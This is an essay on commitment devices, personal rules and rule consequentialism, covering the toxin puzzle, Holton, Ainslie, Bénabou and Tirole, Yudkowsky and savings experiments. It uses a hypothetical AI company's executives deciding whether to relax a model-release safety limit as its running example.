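Gauthier and McClennen accept that their argument covers this case. On their view, if you did well to adopt the plan, you are rationally required to drink the toxin, and people who reason this way can form the intention and get rich. Many philosophers think this shows a flaw in the argument. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both answers and also examines Kavka's own conclusion that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it.

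The philosopher Michael Bratman wanted a theory that tells people to resist temptation but doesn't tell them to drink the toxin. He added a "no-regret" condition, which Richard Holton summarises in lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare. Under this condition, you should stick to a plan against your present preference only if, when the plan ends, you would be glad to have kept it and would regret having dropped it. The filmgoer meets the condition because, after the fourth Saturday, he will be glad he waited for the 13 and would have regretted settling for the 8. The toxin drinker doesn't meet it, because he would end up ill with the same money he would have had anyway.

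This fits most people's intuitions about both cases, but it is less clear why a person's view at the end of the plan should decide the matter. Regret also depends on luck. If Larkfield releases its model and nothing goes wrong, the executives may never regret it, even if the risk was far too high. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, so he doesn't treat the condition as a rule without exceptions. In later work he moved away from the idea that a rational person acts against his present preferences, and suggested that the person may be under rational pressure to change them.

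Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan at all. When someone surfs the web instead of writing a memo, one more second never determines whether she finishes. She has to stop in time, but many stopping points would do, and it doesn't matter whether she chose one beforehand. This seems right for memos, but it helps less where a single lapse does the damage, as releasing a dangerous model might.

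### Holton on temptation and judgement

In all of these accounts, the tempted person can see his situation accurately. The filmgoer on the third Saturday isn't wrong about any film. But in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton argues that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement" (quoted in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions*). On this view, a smoker who has quit and then accepts a cigarette at a party has usually come to think that one cigarette is fine. Larkfield's executives, who decided that the count was really nine, fit this description well.

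Holton therefore rejects the traditional definition of weakness of will as acting against one's better judgement. The smoker at the party does what he now judges best, so on that definition he isn't weak. Holton thinks the smoker is weak because he revised an intention he should have kept.

A resolution, in Holton's sense, is an intention that a person forms to resist desires he expects to have later. It combines an intention to do something, such as not smoking, with a second intention not to let those desires deflect him from the first. It works by keeping him from reconsidering. If a smoker at a party never asks himself whether one cigarette would be so bad, his corrupted judgement can't lead him to the wrong answer.

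This also gives Holton an answer to the charge that a resolute person chooses what he likes less. His lecture notes (Holton 2009, in *Strength of Will*) separate two principles. The stronger one forbids an intention if you believe that you *would* rationally revise it if you reconsidered. That rules out nearly every resolution against temptation, since the filmgoer who reconsiders on the third Saturday will compare 8 with 6.5 and go. The weaker principle forbids an intention only if you believe that you *should* reconsider and revise it when the time comes, so a person can satisfy it by having good reason not to reopen the question.

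Refusing to reconsider a resolution can also be stubbornness. For Holton, refusing is reasonable if the doubt comes from the temptation the resolution was meant to resist, or if the person is in a worse state to judge than when they made it. It is stubborn if circumstances have changed so that the resolution no longer serves its purpose. Someone who has resolved to run every morning should not reconsider because the bed is warm, but should if she has sprained her ankle. A slightly sore ankle on a cold morning is a harder case, because the soreness is relevant but also gives her a convenient excuse to stay in bed.

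According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton cites research suggesting that addicts, unlike other people who give in to temptation, often take the drug while still judging that they shouldn't. If so, keeping the question closed should help less with addiction, where judgement is not the main thing that fails. He also cites evidence that resisting temptation uses up willpower, much as exercise tires a muscle. That evidence now looks weak, because when 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the standard effect in a project published in 2016, the average result was close to zero. Holton's claim about judgement doesn't depend on this effect, and research on motivated reasoning supports the claim independently.

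*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops a more serious objection, that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. If a craving can make the smoker believe that one cigarette is harmless, it can also make him believe that reconsidering is harmless. At Larkfield, another look at the test was enough.

Habits can partly protect a plan from temptation. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses that people often fail to reconsider out of habit, without deciding not to. A habit doesn't need the tempted person's approval each time, so there are fewer judgements for temptation to bias. Bratman justifies such habits by their general results, with limits meant to stop people from following a rule for its own sake when it clearly does harm. But habits take repetition to build, and a company may face its most important release decision only once.

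### When new information may arrive

Strotz's puzzle assumes the future turns out as expected. When it doesn't, changing the plan may simply be sensible. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often. He also pointed out that people pay to keep their options open.

Suppose the cinema might cancel the last film, and would announce this on the morning of the third Saturday. Someone who waits regardless gets 13 or nothing, which on average beats the naive chooser's 8 only if the chance of cancellation is below 5 in 13, or about 38%. A better plan is to wait *unless the cinema announces a cancellation*, which yields 13 or 8. This works because an announcement is easy to verify. If his exception were "unless the last film looks disappointing", he would have to judge that when the great film was about to start, and he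 could probably find a bad review.

The present-bias formula also suggests reconsidering a plan while all the options are still in the future, because beta distorts comparisons between now and later but not between two later dates. On the second Saturday, the films worth 8 and 13 are both still to come, so beta halves both values and he ranks them as he would have at the start. Strotz made a similar proposal about saving. He would trust a well-informed person to plan how to divide his money over the rest of his life, provided the plan started a couple of years after he made it.

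Larkfield could apply this by accepting the argument about outdated software for next quarter's test while keeping to the count of 12 in this one. The delay gives the executives time to find out whether the argument is correct or an excuse. If it is correct, the company loses a quarter's sales on one model. If it is an excuse, they have given up little by waiting. News that the model is more dangerous than they thought shouldn't have to wait, because acting on it goes against the temptation.

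Planning for news that nobody imagined is harder. A newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports an argument by Chloé de Canson that people should give some positive probability to possibilities they haven't thought of. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a planner who can't draw the whole decision tree should put a rough value on each point past which she can't foresee what happens, as chess programs do with positions they can't search to the end. In January, Larkfield's executives could use such an estimate to decide how much the option to reopen their limit in March is worth, but they would still need to decide who could reopen it.

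## Personal rules, and why one lapse can destroy them

Larkfield's executives face a release decision every quarter, much as an ex-smoker has to refuse a cigarette at every party. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that this repetition lets people control themselves without ropes or fines. They adopt a personal rule, a standing policy of treating each choice as a precedent for all similar ones. Someone who thinks "if I smoke tonight, I'll smoke at every party" has much more at stake tonight than one cigarette.

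The idea is old. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) mentions that Ainslie himself finds it in Aristotle, in Kant, and in Victorian psychologists who thought that a little backsliding could undo the will. Ainslie's contribution was to connect it to the way people discount delayed rewards.

### Adding up the later rewards

Ainslie's theory rests on a hyperbolic discount curve:

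value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the person is. The curve drops steeply over short delays and flattens out over long ones.

Someone with a k of 1 per day who can have 50 now or 100 after a day and a half takes the 50, because the delayed 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 1.5) = 40 to him. Suppose the same choice comes up every five days, and he decides today's choice and the next three together.

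| Choice made on | Value today of taking 50 | Value today of waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Day 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Day 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Day 15 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Total (before rounding) | 66.0 | 67.0 |

Waiting now wins narrowly. The 50 is still worth more to him in today's pair, but the 100 is worth more in each later pair, and together those later gains outweigh today's loss. If he bundled today's choice with only the next two, the 50s would still win by 62.9 to 61.3.

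Bundling doesn't change the choice of someone who discounts at a constant rate. If he values the 100 at 40 today, every later pair has the same ratio of 50 to 40, so adding more pairs never changes which total is larger.

### Bargaining with later selves

The table applies only if he can settle all four choices at once. Usually he can't, and the plan that looks best to him today is to take the 50 now and start waiting next time. In five days, the same plan will look best again.

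Ainslie, in *Recursive Self-Prediction*, compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Here the players are one person at different times, and each would like to indulge while all the later ones hold out. The comparison is loose because Friday's self can't punish Monday's. But Friday's self can give up on the rule if Monday's self breaks it, and Monday's self cares whether that happens.

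The bargain depends on a person's forecast of his own behaviour. He can't be sure what he will do in five days, and his best evidence is what he does in similar situations, including this one. Ainslie describes such choices as test cases, and he thinks people experience the extra motivation they get from seeing them this way as willpower.

On the table's figures, taking the 50 today gains him 10, while waiting on the three later occasions would gain him about 11 in today's terms. Suppose he is certain that if he gives in now, he will give in every time. Waiting today is then worthwhile only if he is more than about 91% confident (10 divided by 11) that he would wait on the later occasions too. If earlier lapses have reduced his confidence to 60%, the expected gain from the later occasions is only 6.6, so he takes the 50. This new lapse lowers his confidence further.

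The more occasions a personal rule covers, the less confident a person needs to be to keep it. If the rule bundles nine later choices with the present one, about 51% confidence is enough.

### Bénabou and Tirole on self-reputation

In a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people don't know how strong their will is, and a lapse gives them real information about it. This would explain why a person can't just forgive himself and start again tomorrow, as he presumably could if the lapse mattered only because he treated it as a precedent.

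The numbers in this example are invented but fit the model. A man has Saturday and Sunday to work on a book. Each morning he can lie on the sofa, which is worth 2, or start writing. If he starts, by the afternoon he will want to stop. Stopping halfway is worth 3. Finishing the day's pages is worth 10, minus 3 for the effort. That afternoon, the effort feels like 3.75 if his will is strong and 7.5 if it is weak. Finishing is worth 7 more than stopping before subtracting the effort, so without any thought for Sunday, he would finish if strong-willed and stop if weak-willed.

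On Sunday morning, staying on the sofa feels worth 4 to him. Starting work is worth 7 to him if he is strong-willed and 3 if he isn't, so he starts only if he thinks there is at least a 25% chance that he is strong-willed.

Suppose he began the weekend with that much confidence but discovers on Saturday afternoon that his will is weak. By Sunday he will remember whether he stopped but not how strong the urge to stop was. If he stopped, he will conclude that he is weak-willed and stay on the sofa, getting 2 when he could have had 3. Holding out makes Saturday worse by 0.5 (7.5 against 7) but protects a gain of 1 on Sunday, so he holds out.

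The rule works only if he reliably remembers his lapses. If he remembered them only 40% of the time, he would lose just 0.4 on average by stopping, so he would stop. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people keep money for different purposes in separate envelopes, even though they can raid any envelope whenever they like. Raiding the rent envelope is harder to forget than spending too much from a single wallet.

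The model also implies that outside control can weaken self-control. If someone else had forced the man to work on Saturday, he would have learned nothing about his own will. The forced work is still worth it for people with very little self-confidence, but it deprives people with somewhat more of a chance to build the confidence they would need on Sunday.

Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether rules work because of self-reputation. Their model is also odd in that the weak-willed man holds out partly to keep Sunday's self from learning that he is weak-willed.

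### Why bright lines resist excuses

A lapse damages a rule only if the person recognises it as a lapse. Someone who has resolved to drink "in moderation" can nearly always judge that tonight's third glass is moderate. In terms of the table, he collects the extra 10 today and believes the later 11 is safe. A bright line is a limit so clear that a person can tell at once whether he has crossed it. A rule of no alcohol at all is a bright line, so the first glass is clearly a test case.

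People also save a rule by treating a lapse as an exception. A man who drinks at his sister's wedding can decide that weddings don't count. This can be sensible, because drinking at a wedding then predicts only what he will do at weddings. The exception works best when it is rare and he can't bring it about himself. Schelling's smoking rule failed on this point, because he could turn a sandwich into an evening meal whenever he wanted a cigarette.

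Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to cover excuses. On some days holding out is unusually hard, for example because the person is ill. This gives four possible rules:

| Rule | On an ordinary day | On a hard day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Only the strong-willed hold out | Everyone gives in |
| Flexible | Everyone holds out | Everyone gives in |
| Bright line | Everyone holds out | Only the strong-willed hold out |
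| Compulsive | Only the strong-willed hold out | Only the strong-willed hold out |

The flexible rule is often the best, but it works only if people can tell afterwards whether a day was hard or ordinary. If they can't, a weak-willed person who gives in on an ordinary day can tell himself that it was a hard one. Giving in then damages his reputation too little to deter him, and the flexible rule stops working. People then either give in on some ordinary days or hold out on days when they would do better to make an exception.

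So the case for bright-line rules depends on how easily a person can check his own excuses. He can use a thermometer to check whether he had a fever, but he could claim to have been under a lot of stress in most weeks of the year.

### Do people really bundle their choices?

The most relevant experiment, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, is by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001). Kirby and Guastello first found two sums of money for each subject, such that the subject would take the smaller sum today over the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told subjects that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time.

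Merely knowing this led 33% of subjects to switch to the larger, later sum. When the researchers suggested that today's choice was the best guide to their later choices, 46% switched, but with so few subjects the difference from 33% could have been due to chance. When a single choice settled all five occasions, 84% switched.

The gap between 33% and 84% matters a lot for Ainslie's theory. Adding up the rewards works well when someone else ties the choices together, but a personal rule requires people to tie them together themselves, and two thirds of these subjects didn't. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, lists only four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results.

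Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, ran a larger online study with 252 people. They offered $500 now or $1,000 later and adjusted the delay until each person found the two about equally attractive. The typical delay was 266 days for a single payment. When they split the same totals into instalments, it rose to 443 days per instalment with three instalments and 715 with nine. In earlier experiments the total grew with the number of rewards, so people might have waited because more money was at stake. Stein and Madden ruled this out by holding the totals constant.

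However, the money was hypothetical and one choice fixed every instalment, so this is good evidence for the arithmetic but little evidence of whether people link choices they remain free to change. The same is true of the animal experiments. Stein and Madden report that in two of them, the animals became more willing to wait as the number of rewards in the bundle grew. Those studies were small, and an animal that responds to bundled rewards has not necessarily made a rule.

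Bundling may work better for harms than for rewards. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) reports a larger effect for delayed losses than for gains among cigarette smokers.

*Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* (Khan and Dhar, 2007) reports the most awkward results for the theory. In one experiment, 80 students chose either a highbrow or a lowbrow film to rent for free. Of those who thought this was their only choice, 57.5% picked lowbrow, compared with 80% of those who expected another free rental the following week. In a similar experiment with magazines, the figures were 53% and 83%.

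People seem to have indulged themselves because they expected to behave better later. In a further experiment, 67% predicted that they would choose a serious magazine the next week, but only 36% of a comparable group did so when the time came. When the researchers told students that next week's snack would definitely be plain yogurt, 90% took a cookie this week. The figure was 70% among students who would have a free choice next week and 47.5% among those who expected no second snack.

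Khan and Dhar's subjects had only one later choice to think about, and in the table even two are too few to make waiting worthwhile. That could explain why the prospect of another choice failed to help, but not why it made people *more* indulgent. The better explanation is that seeing a choice as one of a series helps only those who believe that today's choice predicts the rest, while others feel free to indulge today and start restraining themselves tomorrow.

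### After the first lapse

The psychologist Alan Marlatt called the collapse that can follow a lapse the "abstinence violation effect". Someone who breaks a vow to abstain blames his character, concludes that he can't keep the vow, and stops trying. Bright lines could make this worse. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychologists who argue that zero-tolerance campaigns against drugs often backfire because even a minor slip can destroy a person's confidence.

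Former smokers describe a similar pattern in interviews reported in *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse*. Those who had lapsed during earlier attempts to quit, before they used e-cigarettes, said that full relapse had usually followed soon after. One man went from an occasional cigarette to a couple more and then back to ten a day. Some interviewees had concluded that a single cigarette would lead to a full relapse, and this belief helped them stay off cigarettes altogether.

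Their stories fit Ainslie's theory, but they also fit a simpler one, in which nicotine revives the craving whatever the smoker believes about his rule. We therefore can't tell from memories of past attempts which theory is right.

*Examining Links Between Distinct Affective States and Tobacco Lapse* gives somewhat better evidence, because its 220 African American adult participants recorded their feelings and smoking as they went about their lives. They were more likely to lapse when they felt more ashamed than usual, even after the researchers adjusted for whether they had lapsed at the previous report. Shame may therefore help turn one cigarette into several, though the study can't show that it caused the lapses. The study also didn't test whether the smokers had come to expect less of themselves, as Ainslie's account requires.

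Guilt may help more before a lapse than after one. Khan and Dhar found that students who expected to choose a snack again later anticipated less guilt about choosing the cookie, and that this statistically accounted for why they chose it more often.

### Evidence about the future, or a cause of it?

Bratman objected that Ainslie confuses evidence with causes. If a man takes a drink tonight, that may show he is the sort of person who will drink tomorrow, but it doesn't make him drink tomorrow. Refusing the drink to get better evidence about himself would change the evidence without changing what he does tomorrow.

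People do behave this way. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky in which subjects held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart kept the hand in longer, and those who believed the opposite took it out sooner, even though neither action could change their hearts.

Ainslie replies that self-control differs from a heart condition because a person's forecast of his own behaviour helps cause that behaviour. If the man drinks tonight, he will expect less of himself tomorrow, and he will be more likely to drink then because he has less to lose. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because each choice changes the forecast and the forecast then affects the next choice.

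The reply seems right as far as it goes, but tonight's drink affects tomorrow only through what the man concludes from it about his willpower. A man who was certain of his willpower would learn nothing from one drink, so Bénabou and Tirole's explanation depends heavily on their assumption that people are unsure of themselves.

### When the rule becomes a compulsion

The same fear of setting a precedent can make people too strict. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a strong-willed person who doubts himself may hold out even when this does him more harm than good, because giving in would look like weakness. They suggest that this may explain the behaviour of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. Such strictness is more likely when someone has little confidence in himself and can't easily verify his excuses, which are also the conditions in which a bright line is most attractive.

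Experiments by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, which Bénabou and Tirole review, provide some evidence of milder cases. About a quarter of subjects chose a luxury prize, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. They said they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on things like rent. These people were binding themselves to *indulge*, which makes sense only if their everyday rule was stricter than they wanted.

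### From one person to a company

Some of this applies to Larkfield. If the executives accept the argument about outdated software in March, everyone at the company will expect them to find another argument in June, and the safety team may put less effort into a test that doesn't decide anything.

A company can keep better records than a person can. Minutes of the March meeting would stop anyone from forgetting the exception, and if they also recorded the reasons, later executives could check whether the software really was outdated. A flexible rule would therefore be more workable for a company than for a lone dieter.

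Bundling carries over less well because it requires the person who gives something up today to care about the later rewards. An executive who expects to leave after two more releases may count only three choices, and the table shows that taking the 50 is still the higher-valued option with three choices. Her successors might benefit from her restraint, but she has less reason to value that than a smoker has to value his own health in ten years.

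Turnover also changes what people can infer from a lapse. A smoker who gives in learns something about the willpower he will have to rely on tomorrow. If all five of Larkfield's executives left after March, their decision would be little evidence of their replacements' willpower. The new executives could restore the limit without feeling like failures, but a perfect record inherited from their predecessors would likewise give them no grounds for trusting themselves to maintain it.

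## When a fixed rule does better than judging each case

An ex-smoker keeps his personal rule because a lapse tonight would make it harder not to smoke tomorrow. Larkfield's limit could be worth keeping even if the executives were only ever going to make one release decision. They might do better to stop at ten break-ins than to weigh the evidence in March, because they would weigh it badly. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether it makes sense to follow a rule for this kind of reason.

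### Rules chosen for their results

Consequentialists judge acts, laws and habits by how good their results are, but they almost never recommend working out, each time, which act would do the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains why. People often don't know what the results will be, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also miscalculate, especially when they are hurried or biased. And if everyone knew that others would lie or steal whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, trust might break down, although Peter Singer and David Lewis both argued that it wouldn't.

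Most consequentialists tell people to follow rules such as "don't steal" in ordinary life. John Stuart Mill compared such rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea with the astronomical calculations already done.

In a 1955 article, John Rawls separated the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. A legislator can ask whether punishment does any good, but a judge should ask only whether this defendant broke the law. Similarly, a baseball player can't get a fourth strike by arguing that it would be best on the whole, since the rules allow three. Rawls's distinction works less well for Larkfield, because a company can release models without having any limit.

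Brad Hooker, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, goes further than Mill's almanac comparison. He holds that an act is *wrong* if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. Those results include the burden of teaching the code. In his example, a complicated code does 5 units more good than a simple one, but teaching it takes away 7 units of good instead of 1, so the simple code is better overall.

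R. M. Hare's two-level view, set out in a 1981 book, is a weaker claim. Hare thought the right act is the one with the best results, but that only an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses could safely look for it every time. He thought humans should mostly follow simple principles, and save critical thinking for choosing those principles and for when they conflict. One of his reasons was that people under temptation are prone to special pleading. Larkfield needs only Hare's claim, because it has to choose how to make decisions but can leave open what ultimately makes them right.

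### Rule worship and collapse

J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that it is "rule worship" to obey a rule when we know that breaking it would do more good. For example, a sailor who finds a misprint in the almanac shouldn't follow it if doing so would put the ship on the rocks.

Hooker replies that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. He thinks most of us already believe we should keep a promise when breaking it would do only slightly more good, and he counts his theory's fit with such beliefs in its favour. Critics, including Card (2007) in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argue that the theory is inconsistent. If good results are the reason for having a rule, it seems arbitrary to ignore them when deciding whether to follow it.

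Some gains from breaking a rule are also illusory. In an example from LessWrong's *ethical injunction*, a priest could prevent a murder by reporting what he heard in confession. But the murderer confessed only because priests don't report confessions. If priests made an exception for murder, murderers wouldn't confess to them, and the priest would have nothing to report.

Smart's objection applies to someone who has, as he put it, perfect faith in the impartiality of the calculation. Larkfield's executives may believe that releasing the model would do more good, but they have no reason for that much faith in their own impartiality. If a reviewer with no stake in the launch confirmed that the software was outdated and the model harmless, the objection would apply again.

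David Lyons raised another objection to rule consequentialism in a 1965 book. If stealing would do more good than harm in some situation, then "don't steal, except in that situation" has better results than "don't steal", so a rule consequentialist should prefer it. The same goes for every other exception worth making. The final rule permits exactly the acts that case-by-case judgement would permit, so rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism, the theory it was supposed to replace.

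A fixed rule can do better than judging each case partly because, as Hooker argues, nobody could learn a rule with thousands of exceptions. People also misapply exceptions, even sound ones. If Larkfield changed its rule to "stop at ten, unless the model is really safe", an impartial person would use the exception to release only safe models. The executives would also release some dangerous models that they had talked themselves into calling safe.

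### Discounting reasons that suit the reasoner

If the executives know that their interest in a launch tends to lead them to arguments for an exception, whether or not the model is safe, they should give such an argument less weight than they normally would. Having found one is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues for a fixed rule about seizing power. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than those in charge, and then to serve their own interests once they took over. If our minds are "corrupted hardware" in this way, a person's belief that their seizing power would help everyone is weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky recommends a rule that sounds contradictory: people should never cheat their way into power for the good of the group, even when doing so would be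 good for the group. He still counts this as consequentialism, applied to ways of thinking.

His evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the argument requires only that people be biased, whatever the cause. The bargaining experiments found such a bias in people with a few dollars at stake.

Yudkowsky argues that knowing about a bias isn't enough to correct for it, because the correction comes from the same biased mind. An executive who says, "I know I want this launch, I've allowed for that, and the software really was outdated," is still relying on judgement that the wish to launch may have biased. Yudkowsky adds that some acts, such as deceiving oneself, usually go well but occasionally go disastrously for reasons the person never considered, so weighing the known risks more carefully wouldn't help.

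### When the rule wins

How much bias it takes to justify a rule depends on how often the rule is wrong. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 to everyone concerned, before subtracting the harm. In 80% of cases the model is safe enough that the harm is 4, for a net gain of 6. In the other 20% the harm is 40, for a net loss of 30.

Perfect judgement would release only the safe models and earn an average of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 per decision. Biased judgement also releases a share *p* of the dangerous ones, which loses an average of 0.2 × 30 × *p* = 6*p* per decision and leaves 4.8 − 6*p*. A rule that stops every dangerous model, but also a share *q* of the safe ones, earns 4.8(1 − *q*). The rule therefore does better than biased judgement when *q* is below 1.25*p*.

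| | Average value per decision |
|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 4.8 |
| Biased judgement, p = 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Rule, q = 0.2 | 3.84 |
| Rule, q = 0.5 | 2.4 |

When p is 0.3, the rule can stop up to 37.5% of the safe models and still do better than the executives. It does much better if it stops only 20%.

The two methods differ only when the rule would stop a model that the executives would release. In 100 decisions, a rule with a q of 0.2 stops all 20 dangerous models and 16 of the 80 safe ones. The executives would release those 16 and six of the dangerous ones. Letting them overrule the rule would therefore gain 16 × 6 = 96 and lose 6 × 30 = 180. With a q of 0.5, the rule stops 40 safe models, so letting them overrule it would gain 40 × 6 = 240 and still lose 180.

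The stakes matter as much as the bias, and a crude rule is easier to justify when the possible harm is disastrous than when it is rare and moderate. If a dangerous release did 400 of harm instead of 40, a company that never released anything would do better than one whose executives passed more than about 6% of the dangerous models. If only 2% of models were dangerous, with harm back at 40 and p still at 0.3, the rule could stop no more than about 3% of the safe models and still do better than judging each case.

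### Does the argument prove too much?

If people had to distrust every conclusion that served their own interests, they could hardly act at all. An employee who thinks she deserves a pay rise may be right. Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite bias to ours, which exaggerate the harm their self-serving acts do to others. Without a rule requiring them to look after themselves, they would die from refusing to breathe someone else's oxygen.

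The figures above suggest a fairly modest discount on the executives' approval. With p at 0.3, they approve 86 models in every 100, of which 80 are safe, so their approval raises the chance that a model is safe from 80% to 93%. If Larkfield had no rule to use instead, it should act on that approval unless p were above 0.8, in which case it would do better to release nothing. So the bias argument does not justify a ban by itself, and anyone who uses it to defend a rule must also show that the rule is reasonably accurate.

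The argument can also count against caution. A safety team may get more staff when it finds more dangers, and founders with unsold shares have a reason to fear an accident. The executives have to work out whether their interests, overall, favour releasing or stopping. If they can't tell, they have no general reason to trust a decision to stop more than a decision to release.

A sceptic could distrust the limit too, because the same biased executives thought of it. But the limit might cost them money, so their decision to adopt it in January deserves less suspicion than a conclusion that would make them richer. Yudkowsky reports that people who want to revise their ethics nearly always want to make them more lenient, which is what we would expect if self-interest partly drove the revisions. This is only his impression, but a company could check its own record by counting how many of its revisions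 loosened a limit and how many tightened one.

The argument for fixed rules can also be abused. A manager can tell staff who object to an order that their judgement is unreliable and that they should follow the rules. But the manager's judgement has the same weakness, and he probably has more to gain from the order than they have from objecting.

Yudkowsky stops short of endorsing rules that hold regardless of what a person believes. He recalls the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in 1944 to keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman had found them on board and let them stay, but they didn't warn him, and eighteen people died in the sinking. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. They were risking their own lives, so self-interest is a poor explanation for why they thought the sinking was justified.

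### A limit on one side

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask what mixture of rules and free judgement is best. In their model, a person decides in advance which options to leave open to his later self, who will know how much he needs the money but will also be too keen to spend it. Nobody else can check how great the need is.

An invented example follows their model. A man will receive $100 to divide between spending and saving. In advance, he values the result as

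θ × log(spending) + log(saving)

where θ (theta) is his need, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. When the money arrives, he multiplies the value of saving by a β of 0.8, the same kind of present bias as in the film example.

| Need (θ) | Best spending, judged in advance | What he spends if free | What he spends under the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $38 | $38 |
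| 1.0 | $50 | $56 | $56 |
| 1.5 | $60 | $65 | $56 |

The best limit is a spending cap of about $56, which is the same as a minimum saving of $44. Below the cap he can spend as he likes. He overspends a little, but he still spends more when his need is greater, and a tighter cap would prevent some of that adjustment.

No possible need could justify spending above $60, so the planner loses nothing by forbidding his later self to do it. The best cap is lower than $60. It does some harm when the need is 1.5 and he should spend $60, but it also stops him from spending $58 when the need is 1.1 and $52 would be right. The best cap equals the amount he would have chosen in advance for the average need among the cases where it limits his spending.

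If the temptation is stronger, the best limit is lower. With a β of 0.5, the best limit in this example is $50. He wants to spend at least that much whatever his need, so he spends $50 every time, and the limit becomes a fixed rule.

Amador and colleagues prove that if need has an upper bound, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which caps spending. A minimum alone is best only if the likelihood of greater needs doesn't fall too steeply. For a β of 0.8, a need that is 1% greater must be no more than about 6% less likely, at least over the range where the saver is free to choose. When this condition fails, he can do better by also ruling out some amounts below the cap. If need has no upper bound and extreme needs are common enough, it can be best to have no limit at all, since any cap might block spending in a real emergency.

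The same reasoning applies to other cases where someone has better information but a known bias in one direction. Amador and colleagues apply it to a government that knows more than voters about public services but is biased towards overspending, and arrive at a spending cap. Larkfield could require at least four weeks of testing before a release and let the executives test for longer. It would have little reason to set a maximum, as long as their bias is towards releasing early.

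All this assumes that outsiders can't check the later self's reasons. If they can check them easily, a limit with an escape clause can be better still, as Halac and Yared show for a similar model in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*.

### When the rule-writer is biased or ignorant

The planner in the savings example has no bias and knows exactly how strong the later temptation will be. Larkfield's executives own shares and have little experience with the test in January, so they might write a rule that lets some dangerous models through.

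If the rule misses a share *m* of the dangerous models, it yields 4.8(1 − q) − 6m, and it does better than biased judgement only when q is below 1.25(p − m). With p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, the rule does better if it misses 10% of the dangerous models (3.24 against 3.0) but worse if it misses 20% (2.64 against 3.0). A rule that misses as many dangerous models as the executives would have missed in March can't do better than their judgement, however few safe models it stops.

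A biased author sets a rule's limit too high, so m rises and q probably falls. The rule may look good because it rarely gets in the way. An ignorant author sets the limit in the wrong place or counts the wrong thing, which can raise both m and q. Having an outsider write the rule deals with the bias but may make the ignorance worse.

Suppose the executives' own rule would miss 20% of the dangerous models and stop 5% of the safe ones, while an outsider's would miss 5% and stop 30%. The executives' rule would yield 3.36 and the outsider's 3.06, so the executives' rule would be better despite their bias. If a dangerous release did 70 of harm instead of 40, the outsider's rule would be better, yielding 2.76 compared with 2.16. The greater the possible harm, the stronger the case for having someone without a stake write the rule, even if it stops too many safe models.

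Larkfield could estimate q by applying the limit to older models that turned out to be harmless and counting how many it would have stopped. Estimating p would be harder, because few past releases will have done serious harm. The executives' estimate of p is likely to be too low, since people tend to see this kind of bias only in others.

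## Locked accounts, forfeited deposits and advance directives in practice

Anyone who chooses a commitment device has to guess how strong the temptation will be. Economists have run experiments, including three in and around Mindanao in the southern Philippines, in which people made this guess with their own money.

### Locked savings accounts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a savings account that customers could lock. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a small rural bank, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. Marketers offered the locked account to one group, encouraged a second to save more in ordinary accounts, and left the third alone.

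A customer who opened the account chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until she reached it. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but only with proof such as a hospital bill. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so customers had no financial reason to accept the lock.

Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer, including people who turned it down, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group the marketers left alone. This difference was roughly 80% of the average balance before the experiment. Savings had also grown by 288 pesos more than in the group that was only encouraged to save, but that difference could have been due to chance. People assigned to the offer were 6.4 percentage points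 more likely than those only encouraged to save to increase their savings by over a fifth. A few big savers can't distort this measure, so the lock probably had some effect beyond that of the marketer's visit.

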